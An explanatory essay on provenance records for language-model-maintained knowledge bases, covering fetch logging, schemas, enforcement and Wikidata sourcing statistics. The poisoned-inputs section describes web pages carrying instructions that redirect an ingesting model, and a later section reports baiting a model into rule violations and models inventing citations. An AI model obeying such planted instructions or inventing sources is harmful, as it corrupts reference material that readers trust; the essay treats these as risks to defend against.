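# Source, URL and retrieval date: provenance requirements for machine-maintained knowledge bases

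## What a provenance record is, and how a machine maintains a knowledge base

A knowledge base is an organised store of claims that people or programs consult as reference, such as a wiki or a database of facts. In a machine-maintained knowledge base, software does most of the writing. Programs fetch web pages, a language model extracts claims from them and rewrites the affected entries, and people review some or none of the changes. A provenance requirement is a rule that nothing collected by software may enter the knowledge base without a provenance record, which states its source, its web address (URL) and the date the software retrieved it.

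Suppose that a fictional knowledge base about research organisations holds this entry:

> The Corran Institute has 140 staff.

A reader who doubts the number can only search the web. If the search turns up 155, the reader still cannot tell whether the entry was wrong from the start, was right last year, or leaves out part-time staff. Finding 140 on another site settles little either, since that site may have copied the figure from the knowledge base. Here is the same claim with its record:

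> The Corran Institute has 140 staff. Source: Corran Institute, annual report for 2025. URL: corran.example/annual-report. Retrieved: 3 March 2026, 06:10 UTC.

Now the reader can open the address and look for the number. If the page gives 155, it may still have given 140 when it was retrieved in March. A stored copy (the content as fetched, kept unchanged alongside the record) would show whether it did. The reader also learns that the institute is reporting on itself, and can find every other claim that rests on the same report. The record alone doesn't establish whether the institute counted correctly or whether the model took the right number from the page.

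### Source, address and date

The ingester is the program that fetches material and writes its provenance record. In that record, the source is the publisher, author or dataset the material comes from. The URL is the address where the ingester found the material, and the retrieval date is when the ingester fetched it.

None of the three can replace another. The Corran report, for example, might be on the institute's own site, in a funder's repository and on a mirror. A system that stored only URLs would count the three copies as three confirmations of the staff figure instead of one.

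The reverse is also common, with one page holding material from several sources. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *LLM Wiki*, a short note on having a language model keep one's reference files, on a GitHub page on 4 April 2026. By late June readers had added long comments below it, including one with a complete database schema. An ingester that fetched the page in June and recorded Karpathy as the source of everything on it would credit him with a commenter's schema. Similarly, the newsletter page containing the technology reporter Casey Newton's column *An LLM wiki changed how I work* also holds an advertisement for an expense card and news items signed by two colleagues. The newsletter's name, "Platformer", would be an adequate source for the journalism but not for the advertisement.

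The content at a URL can also change. Karpathy's page had the same URL in April and June but different text. If an owner lets a domain lapse, a buyer can publish anything at the exact URL in the old record. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the data behind language models, notes that data sources change over time and that earlier versions may become inaccessible. The retrieval date identifies which version the ingester saw, but without a stored copy or an outside archive, nobody may be able to see that version again.

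The retrieval date is easy to confuse with the publication date and the date a figure describes. The Corran staff figure might give the number of staff on 31 December 2025, in a report that the institute published in February 2026 and the ingester fetched in March. The ingester takes the retrieval date from its own clock but depends on what the publisher printed for the other two.

### How the model writes the pages

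Karpathy contrasts his pattern, the LLM wiki, with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a user uploads a collection of files. For each question, the program retrieves passages that look relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. Karpathy objects that nothing accumulates, so if a question needs five documents, the model must find and combine the fragments again every time. In an LLM wiki, the model combines the information when a source arrives and saves the result.

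Under RAG, the original passages are available when the model answers, so a program can show them beside the answer for the reader to check. A wiki page shows only the model's prose, which may have been revised many times, and the reader cannot check it against the original passage unless somebody kept the link.

The pattern has three layers:

- The raw sources are a folder of articles, papers, images and data files, which the model reads and never alters.
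- The wiki is a directory of text files with summaries, comparisons and pages on particular people, organisations or concepts. The model writes all of it.
- The schema is a file of instructions that sets out the wiki's structure and conventions, and the steps the model should follow when it works on the pages.

Karpathy calls the three operations on the wiki ingest, query and lint. Ingest begins when a person drops a new source into the raw folder and tells the model to process it. In Karpathy's example, the model reads the source, discusses the main points with the person, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises relevant pages and appends an entry to a log. A single source might affect 10 to 15 pages. In fully automatic systems, "ingestion" also includes fetching the outside material.

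To answer a query, the model searches the wiki, reads the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. Karpathy recommends filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages, but such a page has no URL or retrieval date of its own because the model made it from other wiki pages. Those pages' provenance records must be copied into the new page along with the text, or it will appear to have no source.

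Lint, a programmers' word for an automatic search for faults, is a periodic health check. The model looks for contradictions between pages, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that nothing links to, subjects that lack a page, and gaps that a web search could fill. If the model is allowed to run that search itself, it brings in outside material that no person chose.

Karpathy's note requires neither a URL nor a retrieval date. The closest substitutes are the log, where each entry can begin with a date and an article's title, and the index, which may list a date or a count of sources for each page. A log entry records when the source was processed, which can be days after somebody saved it. The entry also covers the whole source, whereas a reader usually doubts a single sentence. The raw folder, whose files must not be changed, is a real strength because it keeps copies of the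 sources. Karpathy offers the pattern as an idea for personal use, with every part optional, and prefers to add sources one at a time and read the results, so the missing fields probably matter little to him. They would matter more when many sources are added at once with less supervision, which he also allows.

Newton's wiki already goes some way in that direction. Newton first gave the model the entire Platformer archive since 2020, and now saves a selection of stories each morning for a script to read and file. The wiki has more than 1,440 pages, and the page on Meta alone is over 12,000 words long. Its timelines link to original sources, which Newton opens before writing or going on a podcast to make sure that the model has not invented anything. This manual provenance check works because the links are there, but it covers only the pages that Newton is about to rely on. The wiki also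 needs almost constant maintenance, because pages grow too long and errors in the code stop processes until somebody fixes them.

The Longterm Wiki, a reference on AI risk that language models write, also automates news collection. According to the site, a program checks 25 configured sources every day and archives the content it fetches. The system routes each news item to the relevant pages, a model writes the updates, and source checks compare claims with the material the pages cite.

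The fields are easiest to record at the start of such a run. The operators chose the sources, the program has just requested the URL, and the computer's clock supplies the retrieval date. Routing makes the record harder to keep, because one article may feed several pages and each page needs its own link back. The model then puts the article into its own words, so a search for matching phrases may no longer find the original.

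Some content in the Longterm Wiki never had an outside source. The wiki's models also supply percentages and letter grades, so a figure without a citation may be a model's guess. A missing record can therefore mean either that the software lost the link or that no source ever existed. If a provenance rule covers only fetched material, readers can't tell these cases apart unless the system also labels its own estimates.

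### Poisoned inputs and stale entries

A poisoned input is material that somebody has planted or altered so that a system that ingests it will hold or repeat something false or harmful. The attacker needs no access to the knowledge base, since editing a page that the ingester already visits can be enough. The page may contain a false statement aimed at readers or an instruction aimed at the model, such as an order to remove a criticism from an entry. If the model processes the page as Karpathy describes, the damage could reach 10 to 15 wiki pages in one pass. The three fields do little to keep a planted page out, because it has a source, a URL and a date like any other. They are more useful once somebody has noticed the falsehood and wants to know where it came from and what else came with it. Hohensinner and colleagues argue that provenance can likewise help investigators trace misinformation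 in a language model's training data back to the flawed source. That is difficult after training because a model's parameters do not by default link back to the texts that shaped them, whereas a sentence in a wiki can carry such a link if the software stored it.

A stale entry is one that was right when the ingester fetched its source but no longer is. For example, the Corran Institute hires 15 people and updates its web page, but the knowledge base still gives its staff count as 140. Karpathy's lint step would catch this only if a newer source had reached the raw folder, because the model compares the wiki only with material it already has. With retrieval dates, a program can list every claim whose source nobody has fetched since March, even when no new source has arrived. Age alone does not make an entry stale, since some facts, such as the date a treaty was signed, do not change. A recent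 retrieval date does not guarantee that an entry is right either, because the page may already have been out of date when the ingester fetched it.

### Why auditors depend on records

A person who checked every change against its source would catch much of this, but the number of changes makes that hard. The Longterm Wiki's daily run covers 25 sources. If each yields one new item a day, and each item touches 10 to 15 pages, as Karpathy suggests, the model revises 250 to 375 pages a day. At five minutes to read each revision and compare it with the source, checking a day's revisions would take 21 to 31 hours. Karpathy's figure may well be too high for ordinary news, but even at two pages an item, checking would take about four hours a day.

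Cost has the same effect. Adding a basic page to the Longterm Wiki costs about $3 to $6, which would pay for 6 to 12 minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour.

People who run these systems have already adapted. One commenter under Karpathy's note describes a wiki of about 7,500 notes, kept for a fleet of self-hosted servers, which programs refill on timers and re-index every ten minutes without the owner's involvement. Another has the model check for contradictions only among pages changed since the last check and their near neighbours, and accepts that two old pages may contradict each other until an occasional full sweep. Hohensinner and colleagues find the same problem in training data, where demand far exceeds what people can verify by hand and automatic filtering is hard to do securely.

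Auditing remains practical. A program can test every record for missing or impossible values, and a person can closely examine a sample of claims. Both checks depend on what the ingester recorded at the time. When a claim has a full record, the auditor can go straight to the source page. Without a record, the auditor must guess the source and may mistake a supporting page found today for the one the model used.

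In the knowledge base that contains the Corran entry, the ingester has stored 2,000 pages, and a model has drawn 10,000 claims from them. That is an average of five per page, though one annual report may be the source of sixty claims and a press notice the source of only one. At three minutes a claim, checking the whole collection once would take one person 500 hours, or twelve and a half weeks of full-time work, and the ingester would keep fetching pages during that time.

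## Deciding which fields are compulsory and refusing entries without them

The estimate of three minutes per claim assumes that the auditor can go straight to the right part of the right page. That is possible only if the designer decided beforehand what each record attaches to and which fields it must contain, and if the software rejects entries that lack those fields.

### Document, passage or claim

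A record can attach to a whole document, a passage or a single claim. Document records need the least storage. The Corran knowledge base would need one for each of its 2,000 stored pages, and at about 500 bytes each they would total one megabyte. A reader who doubts the staff figure would learn that it came from the annual report, but would have to search the whole report to find it. If the entry drew on several documents, the reader might have to search them all, because a list of sources at the foot of an entry doesn't show which source supports which sentence.

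Keeping a record for each claim narrows the search. Copying the full record onto all 10,000 claims would take five megabytes. Storing each record once and linking every claim to it would take two megabytes, assuming perhaps 100 bytes a link. Both are small, but the difference grows with the collection. *Suggesting Citations for Wikidata Claims based on Wikipedia's External References* (Curotto and Hogan, 2020) reports 1.124 billion statements in Wikidata, an open database of facts edited by volunteers and their programs. Full copies for all of them would take about 560 gigabytes, and links about 110. A Wikidata statement consists of an item, a property and a value, such as the album *Pulse*, "performer" and Pink Floyd. According to *RQSS*, by Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill, Wikidata is the only open, general-purpose knowledge base of its type that ties references to single statements.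 DBpedia, which is based on Wikipedia, ties them to whole items.

Some systems also record the source passage. *SSKG Hub* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which a language model turns sustainability reporting standards into triples of subject, relation and object. The platform links every triple to its document and, where it can, to a page and a sentence, so a reviewer can read the evidence beside the triple.

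One sentence is often too little evidence for a claim. Curotto and Hogan read the snippets their search engine selected as support for claims on 25 Wikidata items, and only 9% supported a claim by themselves. Many documents supported the claim only when a reader combined several parts of the text. A model that records the passage while extracting the claim will probably do better than a search engine that looks for one later, but the link should allow more than one passage.

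A sensible arrangement for most machine-maintained knowledge bases is to keep one record for each fetch and link each claim to one or more of those records, noting where in the document the claim appears. Each fetch needs its own record because the text at a URL can change.

### Fields in five existing schemes

In Wikidata, an editor identifies a publication with "stated in" and a web page with "reference URL". Under the December 2016 version of *Help:Sources*, the editor also gives the web page's publication date, and adds "retrieved" only if there is none. That may suit a person citing a newspaper, but an ingester should always record the retrieval date, even when the page has a publication date.

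*PAV ontology* (Ciccarese, Soiland-Reyes and colleagues, 2013) sets out PAV (Provenance, Authoring and Versioning), a vocabulary with separate terms for different ways of using a source. "Retrieved from" means that the stored content is identical to the original, "imported from" that somebody converted it to another format, and "source accessed at" that somebody only consulted it. Each of these three has a matching term for the date. PAV also has "derived from", for new content based on existing content. In an LLM wiki, "retrieved from" would fit the PDF in the raw folder, "imported from" its plain-text version, and "derived from" the sentence that the model wrote.

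PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) also published in 2013, describes a history using entities (such as a file or a claim), activities (such as a fetch or a rewrite) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). For the Corran figure, the ingester fetches the report and generates a stored copy, then a model uses the copy to generate the claim. Wikidata's exported data uses PROV's "was derived from" to attach references to statements. Under PROV, the designer decides which of these relations are compulsory.

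Web archives store what they fetch in WARC files, an international standard format (ISO 28500). Every record in a WARC file begins with headers. "WARC-Target-URI" holds the address, and "WARC-Date" holds the time the capture began. Other headers can hold a content hash and the server's IP address. The server's response follows in the same file, so the metadata and the stored copy stay together. The format has no header for the page's publisher.

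*Knowledge-as-Skill* (Wu, 2026) proposes a layout for knowledge bases that language-model agents browse by themselves, in which each document opens with a header. In Wu's sample header, "generated" records which program wrote the file and when, "verified" names the team that checked it a day later, and "stale_after" gives a date six months after the file was written. The sample identifies its source only by the name of a Word file, with no URL or retrieval date. Wu tested question answering with the whole layout and did not isolate the effect of these fields, so how much they help has not yet been measured.

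| Scheme | Source | Address | Retrieval date | What it adds to the basic three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata references | "stated in" | "reference URL" | "retrieved" | Title, publication date, archived copy, quotation |
| PAV | "provided by" | "retrieved from", "imported from" or "source accessed at" | A matching date term for each | The kind of use: exact copy, conversion or consultation |
| PROV | "was attributed to" | The entity's own identifier | Start and end times of the fetch | Every step from page to claim, and the agent responsible |
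| WARC | None | "WARC-Target-URI" | "WARC-Date" | The response itself, a content hash, the server's IP address |
| Wu's header | "sources" | None in the sample | None in the sample | Who wrote the text, who verified it, and an expiry date |

A complete record for the Corran claim could combine these as follows. The fields marked with an asterisk are compulsory.

```
FETCH RECORD
* record_id:     F-001874
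* source:        Corran Institute
* url:           corran.example/annual-report
* retrieved_at:  2026-03-03T06:10:00Z
  title:         Annual report for 2025
  published:     2026-02
  stored_copy:   copies/F-001874.pdf
  content_hash:  sha256:7b1e... (shortened here)
  fetched_by:    ingester 2.3

CLAIM LINK
* claim_id:      C-009412
* record_id:     F-001874
* relation:      derived from
* location:      page 14, table "Staff"
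  claim:         The Corran Institute has 140 staff.
  describes:     2025-12-31
  generated_by:  extraction model, 2026-03-03T06:12:40Z
  verified_by:   nobody yet
  stale_after:   2027-03-31
```

Of the three basic fields, only the source requires a human decision, and the operator has already made it for any configured site. The publication date is optional because many pages don't give one, and a model required to supply one may invent it. An optional field still needs a value such as "not stated", so that readers can distinguish a page that gives no date from one the program never checked for a date. The expiry date in the sample falls a month after the institute would normally publish its next report.

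### Reject, quarantine or flag

When an entry lacks a compulsory field, the software can reject it, quarantine it until somebody completes the record, or admit it with a visible flag.

Refusing an entry is appropriate when the ingester is at fault. If a freshly fetched page arrives without a URL or a retrieval date, the program has a bug, and once someone fixes it, the program can easily fetch the page again. It should still report each rejection. SSKG Hub, for example, skips malformed triples and warns the operator, who can then adjust the instructions to the model. Without a warning, a source could be missing from the knowledge base for months before anyone noticed.

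Quarantine suits entries with a missing source, because a person can often supply it by looking at the page. He et al. quarantine everything the model extracts as a draft, which experts correct and a senior reviewer certifies. In their trial on one industry standard, twelve experts reviewed 73 draft triples, and 24 did not pass. A check for empty fields would probably not have stopped those 24, since the platform links every triple to its document, but few operators can assign twelve experts to one document. Quarantining only incomplete entries takes much less work. If 2% of the Corran knowledge base's 10,000 claims lacked a field, one person could clear the backlog in about ten hours at three minutes a claim. The model must not be able to read quarantined material when it writes entries, or it will copy unsourced claims into the knowledge base.

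A flag suits old entries that nobody can trace to a source but whose removal would leave a large gap. It also suits a model's own estimates, such as the percentages in the Longterm Wiki, if it names the model and the date. However, a RAG program that retrieves the claim without its flag will present it like any other. Each flag should therefore have a deadline, after which the software hides the claim unless somebody has found a source.

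### Enforcement in code

In an LLM wiki like Karpathy's, the rule would probably begin as a line in the schema file telling the model always to cite its source. The model will usually comply, but nothing happens when it doesn't. A database can refuse the entry outright:

```
CREATE TABLE fetch (
  id            BIGINT PRIMARY KEY,
  source        TEXT NOT NULL CHECK (length(trim(source)) > 0),
  url           TEXT NOT NULL CHECK (length(trim(url)) > 0),
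  retrieved_at  TIMESTAMPTZ NOT NULL
);

CREATE TABLE claim (
  id             BIGINT PRIMARY KEY,
  text           TEXT NOT NULL,
  main_fetch_id  BIGINT NOT NULL REFERENCES fetch(id)
);
```

"NOT NULL" makes a column compulsory, and "REFERENCES" makes the database refuse a claim that points to a record that does not exist. These constraints apply to every program that writes to the tables, including one-off repair scripts. "NOT NULL" alone lets an empty string through in most databases, hence the added length checks. The retrieval date must have no default value, because a default of the current time would replace a missing date with a false one. If all the links between claims and fetches are in a table of their own, the database will accept a claim with no links. The column "main_fetch_id" prevents this by requiring one link on the claim itself, while a separate table holds any others.

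A wiki made of text files has no database columns to make compulsory, so a validator must read each file's header and compare it with a schema. Wu's pipeline ends with a validator called okfcheck, but the design requires only a document's type, title and description, so a file with no sources could pass. In JSON Schema, a common language for such rules, many validators don't check date formats unless the operator turns that check on, so they accept "last spring" as a retrieval date.

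The last place to stop an entry is at publication. A script can check that every changed claim has a provenance record and cancel the update if any record is missing. This catches claims that entered by an unexpected route, such as an answer that the model filed back into the wiki.

Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, built a stricter check into a program that writes briefings on Korean companies. Each document first needs a manifest, a register entry that includes its issuer, its URL or filing identifier, and a checksum. An evidence record then stores hashes of the file and the extracted text, with page or line references where available. The system produces candidate claims from these records. A candidate becomes a source-backed claim only when the system has linked it to a manifest, an evidence record and a particular company, and the program may state only source-backed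 claims as fact. One such claim, taken from a financial statement in the official filings database, is that Samsung Electronics had revenue of 300.9 trillion won in 2024. The system also keeps Karpathy-style wiki pages, but the model may use them only as background because summarising can lose facts.

To test the checks, Ahn and Kim took one valid scenario and introduced seven faults, including faults in its source claims and source links. The checks caught all seven, so they can reject a faulty answer, though the people who wrote the checks also chose the faults. A test with three language models from 2025 is more relevant to a provenance rule. Each model received a small package of approved claims and wrote answers, and in 18 of 270 runs the answer lacked the references that the system had selected. Newer models may omit fewer, but even a 1% omission rate would matter in a knowledge base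 with 10,000 claims.

Ahn and Kim also compared the gate with instructions alone. They gave one model the full set of rules and then tried, in 30 runs, to bait it into recommending a share or revealing internal identifiers. A violation reached the reader in all 30 runs with instructions alone and in none with the gate. An outside filter also stopped the violations, but it refused so often that only 88 of its 120 answers were useful, counting both baited and ordinary runs. The experiment did not test missing sources, so it supports enforcement in code only by analogy. Ahn and Kim also did not test whether the 113 promoted claims were correct.

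### What a soft rule yields

Wikidata, a large and heavily automated knowledge base, has a sourcing rule that its software does not enforce. Under the 2021 version of its verifiability page, every new statement should have a reference, and the editor who adds the statement is responsible for supplying it. *Help:Sources* allows exceptions for undisputed common knowledge (Earth is a planet), links to outside databases where readers can check the value, and items that are their own source, such as a book that names its author.

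In August 2020, Curotto and Hogan found that 68.56% of Wikidata statements cited an external source, 6.02% cited Wikipedia and 25.42% had no reference. The share with any reference was therefore 74.58%, close to the figure of over 73% that Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues give for August 2022. Both figures come from the same statistics page. *Reference statistics in Wikidata topical subsets*, which compares copies of the database from 2016 and 2021, puts the share at about 68%, possibly because it counts differently. The statistics page has since stopped giving sensible output, so the 73% figure is now more than four years old.

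The share of statements without any reference barely changed between 2020 and 2022, but the database grew to more than 1.7 billion statements, so the number without one rose from 286 million to roughly 450 million. Many of these fall under the exceptions and are not violations, but the increase does suggest that volunteers were not catching up.

Wikidata has a property, "imported from Wikimedia project", for recording that a value came from Wikipedia or one of its sister sites. In 2018 the property's description reserved it for bots, the automated programs that edit Wikidata. Yet under *Help:Sources*, a statement with only this reference counts as unsourced, and editors should replace the reference with a more reliable one. A bot could therefore follow the property's instructions and still produce only unsourced statements. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) still discards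 these references when scoring Wikidata items, on the ground that they violate policy. The import reference accurately records where the bot found the value, but not the source behind the Wikipedia article, so a designer would do well to keep the two in separate fields.

Bots make most of the edits, 88% according to one early study. An operator must ask the community's permission for each new task, describe it on a form that has a place for the sources of imported data, and often make 50 to 250 test edits. For *Approving Automation* (2019), Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues read all 681 available requests that the community decided between 2012 and 2018. The community approved 600 of them (88%), including 85 of the 109 (78%) in which the researchers could identify no source. The difference in approval rates is hard to interpret because some of those 109 bots used a local file and others only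 moved pages and needed no source, but a missing source clearly did not rule out approval.

Among approved requests, 263 drew on Wikipedia. Only 14 approved tasks added, updated or deleted references, while 302 added claims or statements, though some bots write a reference together with each claim. Requests most often failed because the operator had stopped responding. Doubts about a source mattered in individual cases, such as Phenobot's request to correct species names using a database that the community did not trust.

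Anyone who measures compliance also has to choose the measure with care. Nwachukwu and colleagues score an item's references as

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{0.5\,N + 0.5\,U}{S}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of valid references on the item, *U* the number of different ones, and *S* the number of statements. Suppose that an item has ten statements, five with two different references each and five with none. If no reference appears twice, *N* and *U* are both 10 and the score is a perfect 1, although half the statements are unsourced. Conversely, ten statements that all correctly cite the same report score 0.55. The formula suits its purpose, which is to find thinly documented items. For a compulsory rule, the better measure is simply the share of claims that have at least one valid record.

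Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues define 40 measures of reference quality. A program can calculate 34 of them without human judgement, including the share of external URLs that still work. Their samples of Wikidata scored an average of 0.58 out of 1.

### Adding references afterwards

Someone who inherits a knowledge base with missing provenance records may hope to fill them in later. Curotto and Hogan tried this for Wikidata by searching the pages that Wikipedia cites, since most well-known Wikidata items have a Wikipedia article whose footnotes should support many of the same facts.

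They extracted 17.8 million usable addresses from English Wikipedia and started downloading the pages in August 2019. By December they had downloaded 2.5 million, about 14%, and progress had almost stopped. Because of redirects, they could match only 83% of the downloaded pages to the articles that cited them.

They therefore completed the download for a sample of 5,000 items and checked 25 by hand. On average, the cited pages supported only 37% of an item's claims. Where a supporting page existed, the search put one in its top five suggestions about 90% of the time. At those rates, an editor would get a usable suggestion for roughly a third of claims. A search across all 2.5 million pages put a relevant page in the top five for only 19% of the claims, because most results were off topic. The hand-checked sample is small, and a modern language model would probably search better than the keyword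 method of 2020. But better search would not help with the other 63% of claims unless it also covered sources outside Wikipedia's footnotes.

Even a successful search may find a page that supports the claim but is not where the claim came from. The original source, and any error in it, remain unknown. An operator who adds references this way should record that the page was found afterwards and give the date of the search. PAV's "source accessed at" fits this case, but "retrieved from" would be false.

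### Filler and sources without a URL

One objection to compulsory fields is that they produce filler. A person or program that cannot proceed without a source will enter something, and a database will accept "web" or "various" as readily as a real source. Wikidata's bots provide an example, although references there are not compulsory. In one version of soweego, a bot that adds statements about musicians and others, the sample reference for an identifier in the music database Discogs reads "stated in: Discogs", with a retrieval date. In another version, the reference for the same identifier reads "based on heuristic: artificial intelligence", also with a date. The second reference usefully describes how the bot reached its conclusion, but it names no source. A check for non-empty references would accept both.

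The designer can reduce filler by asking for less. If the ingester supplies the address and time, nobody has a reason to make them up. The source can come from a list of known publishers, with an option to propose a new one, so that nobody can enter "various". Accepting a value such as "source unknown", and sending those items to quarantine, removes the incentive to invent a name. A plausible but wrong source will still pass every format check, and somebody has to open the page to find the error.

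The other objection is that a compulsory URL shuts out good material such as printed books, interviews, letters and files emailed by a colleague. Material that an ingester fetches from the web always has an address, so the problem arises only when people add files by hand or the knowledge base takes in an internal archive. In those cases, the field can accept any locator that leads another person to the same item. Ahn and Kim accept a filing identifier in place of a URL, and *Help:Sources* has editors cite a particular edition of a book. For an interview, the locator could be the person's name, the date and where the recording is stored. Some material, such as a remark that nobody recorded, will still have no locator. Leaving it out is a loss, but a reader could not have checked it.

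An exception for common knowledge is harder to justify in a machine-maintained system than in Wikidata, where a person decides that nobody could dispute a statement. In a machine-maintained system, the program adding the claim would have to make that judgement, and language models present even their errors as common knowledge.

### Official requirements

Governments have begun to ask for records of where data came from, but mainly for data that developers use to build or run AI systems. The texts below do not require the publisher of a reference work to give a source for each entry.

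The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used, state the period in which they crawled the web, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content supplied. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These details would not let anyone find the page behind a particular claim. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

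California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and the period of collection. The AI company xAI challenged the law in federal court in December 2025. The law concerns data used for training, testing and fine-tuning, so it appears not to cover a knowledge base that a model only consults when it answers a question.

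In May 2025, the US agencies CISA and the NSA published guidance with the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is more relevant to machine-maintained knowledge bases because it covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them. The voluntary guidance recommends that organisations use reliable sources, track provenance and verify data with hashes and digital signatures.

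The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies, has also drawn up a specification for data provenance, which is now going through the standards body OASIS. A talk on the Open Source Initiative's page *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas the specification covers, including source, lineage, legal rights and recency. "Recency" means when the data was generated, so an operator who adopts the standard for web material should check that it has a separate field for the retrieval date.

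## Recording the source, address and date at the moment of retrieval

The ingester has to save the redirects and the server's headers while it fetches a page, because it discards them within a minute and nobody can recover them by visiting the page again. The fetch of the Corran Institute's annual report shows where each value comes from and the usual errors in recording it.

### One fetch, step by step

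The ingester should save each address exactly as found, whether in the operator's list or in a link on another page, before sending a request. A link from the institute's newsletter might end in "?utm_source=newsletter", a tag that tells the institute which mailing brought the visitor. Tracking addresses make one report look like several, producing records with different URLs but the same content hash. Some newsletters route every link through the mailing company's own domain. A record with only that address wouldn't identify the institute or the report, and the link would stop working once the company retired it. A program can strip known tracking tags to make a separate address for comparing records, but it should keep other parameters, because on many sites "?id=4471" selects the page.

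The server may answer with a redirect, a response in the 300 range that gives another address to try. The ingester should log each redirect and save the address that finally supplied the content as the final URL. When a site deletes a page, it often redirects the old address to its home page, so the ingester may save the home page under the title of an annual report, for example. A sign of this is a final URL with nothing after the domain name when the requested URL had a long path, or a sudden increase in records with the same final URL. If the final URL is on a domain that the operator never listed, the source name from the operator's list may also be wrong, and the software should quarantine the entry.

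Each response also has a status code. The code 200 means success, 404 and 410 mean the page is missing, and 401, 403 and 429 usually mean the server has refused the request. A 200 does not guarantee that the page's main content has arrived. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages in October 2026, some from websites of varying popularity and some from the sources cited in a collection of expert-checked answers. Among the pages that returned 200 to a simple download program, 20.9% lacked their main content. The program had received an empty frame waiting for JavaScript, a test for robots, or a "page not found" notice sent with the success code. A language model assigned these labels. When a second model reviewed a sample from one part of the data, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0%, so a fifth is probably about right. At that rate, some 400 of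 the Corran knowledge base's 2,000 stored pages would contain nothing useful.

An error page saved as content is often very short or resembles the site's response to an address that cannot exist. Zhang also requested a page with a random name from each site, and 13.1% of the sites that responded returned a 200 (success) status. Only 42 of those 172 responses redirected to the home page, so a check for home pages would miss most of them. Together, three simple checks (text length, redirects to the home page, and similarity to the site's response to a random address) caught 79% of the unusable pages in the reviewed sample, with a false-alarm rate near 5%.

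The ingester should take the retrieval date and time from its clock when it sends the request, and record them in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A local time without a zone, such as "2026-03-03 06:10", could refer to moments up to 26 hours apart, and an hour of local times repeats when the clocks go back in autumn. The mistake shows when one machine's records all differ from the server's "Date" header by the same number of hours, or when a retrieval time is earlier than the page's publication.

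Even with a correct clock, an ingester can record a misleading date, because many responses come from a cache, a store of recent copies. The cache may be in the ingester's own software, at a content delivery network or at a search engine. A copy from February can then be recorded with a date in March. The ingester should turn off its own cache and save the HTTP header "Age", which estimates how many seconds ago the publisher's server produced or last confirmed the response. Text from a search service usually comes without this header. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), which traced text from test websites into chatbots' answers, found that many chatbots seem to use search-engine results without visiting the site. An ingester that gets its pages through such a service should name the service in the record, because the time the publisher served the text is unknown.

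Next the program compares the number of bytes it received with the length the server reported. If the connection breaks halfway, the saved report will be missing page 14, which contains the staff table. Some servers don't report a length, but a complete PDF has an end marker, and a missing marker usually means the download was cut short.

The program computes the content hash from these bytes before anything reformats them. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same hash. If a page displays the time or a rotating advertisement, the hash changes at every fetch even when the article has not. A second hash, computed from the extracted text, helps distinguish these changes from changes to the article. The SHA-256 hash of an empty file begins with "e3b0c442", so searching for that hash finds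 every fetch that saved nothing.

The stored copy should get its file name from the record number. If the name comes from the URL, the April fetch overwrites the March copy, and the March record's hash no longer matches its file. Pages that depend on JavaScript need a second copy, made by an automated browser that runs the scripts. Zhang's browser took 19.7 seconds for a typical page and the simple program 1.6, so fetching 2,000 pages would take about 11 hours instead of less than one. The simple program missed the main content on 11.4% of the pages where the browser obtained it, but the browser failed on 6.5% of the pages that the simple program read correctly. It makes sense to try the simple program first and start the browser only when the checks fail.

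Text extraction produces another file, and the record should name the extractor and its version. Extractors remove menus and advertisements, and sometimes other text too. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a public log of tests on Wikipedia citations, compares two ways of cleaning the same pages, one of which typically kept about 30% more text. In two cases the extracted text lacked a date, and the model checking the citation made a wrong assumption about the date.

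The ingester writes the record last, once the copy is safely on disk. If it wrote the record first and then crashed, the database would point to a file that does not exist. A failed fetch deserves a log entry as well, so that an auditor can distinguish a page that refused the ingester from one that it never tried. For the Corran report, the fields from the fetch now look like this:

```
record_id:      F-001874
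requested_url:  https://corran.example/annual-report?utm_source=newsletter
redirects:      301 to https://corran.example/annual-report
final_url:      https://corran.example/annual-report
status:         200
retrieved_at:   2026-03-03T06:10:00Z
age_header:     0
bytes:          2418306 (announced: 2418306)
content_hash:   sha256:7b1e... (shortened here)
stored_copy:    copies/F-001874.pdf
text_copy:      copies/F-001874.txt, extractor 1.8
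fetched_by:     ingester 2.3, simple client, server in Frankfurt
```

### Why a model must not fill in the fields

Ordinary code can copy all these values into the record unchanged. A language model that has to supply a URL generates a plausible string, which may match the right address in its input but is not guaranteed to.

Models are unreliable when they cite from memory. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references and checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor. The true rates of invented references are somewhat lower, since 8 of 75 references classed as invented turned out to be real. The ten models also included several small, cheap ones. In a control condition, the models gave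 no references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for them. This result matters more for a provenance rule, because a compulsory source field that the model has to fill in prompts it for a reference every time.

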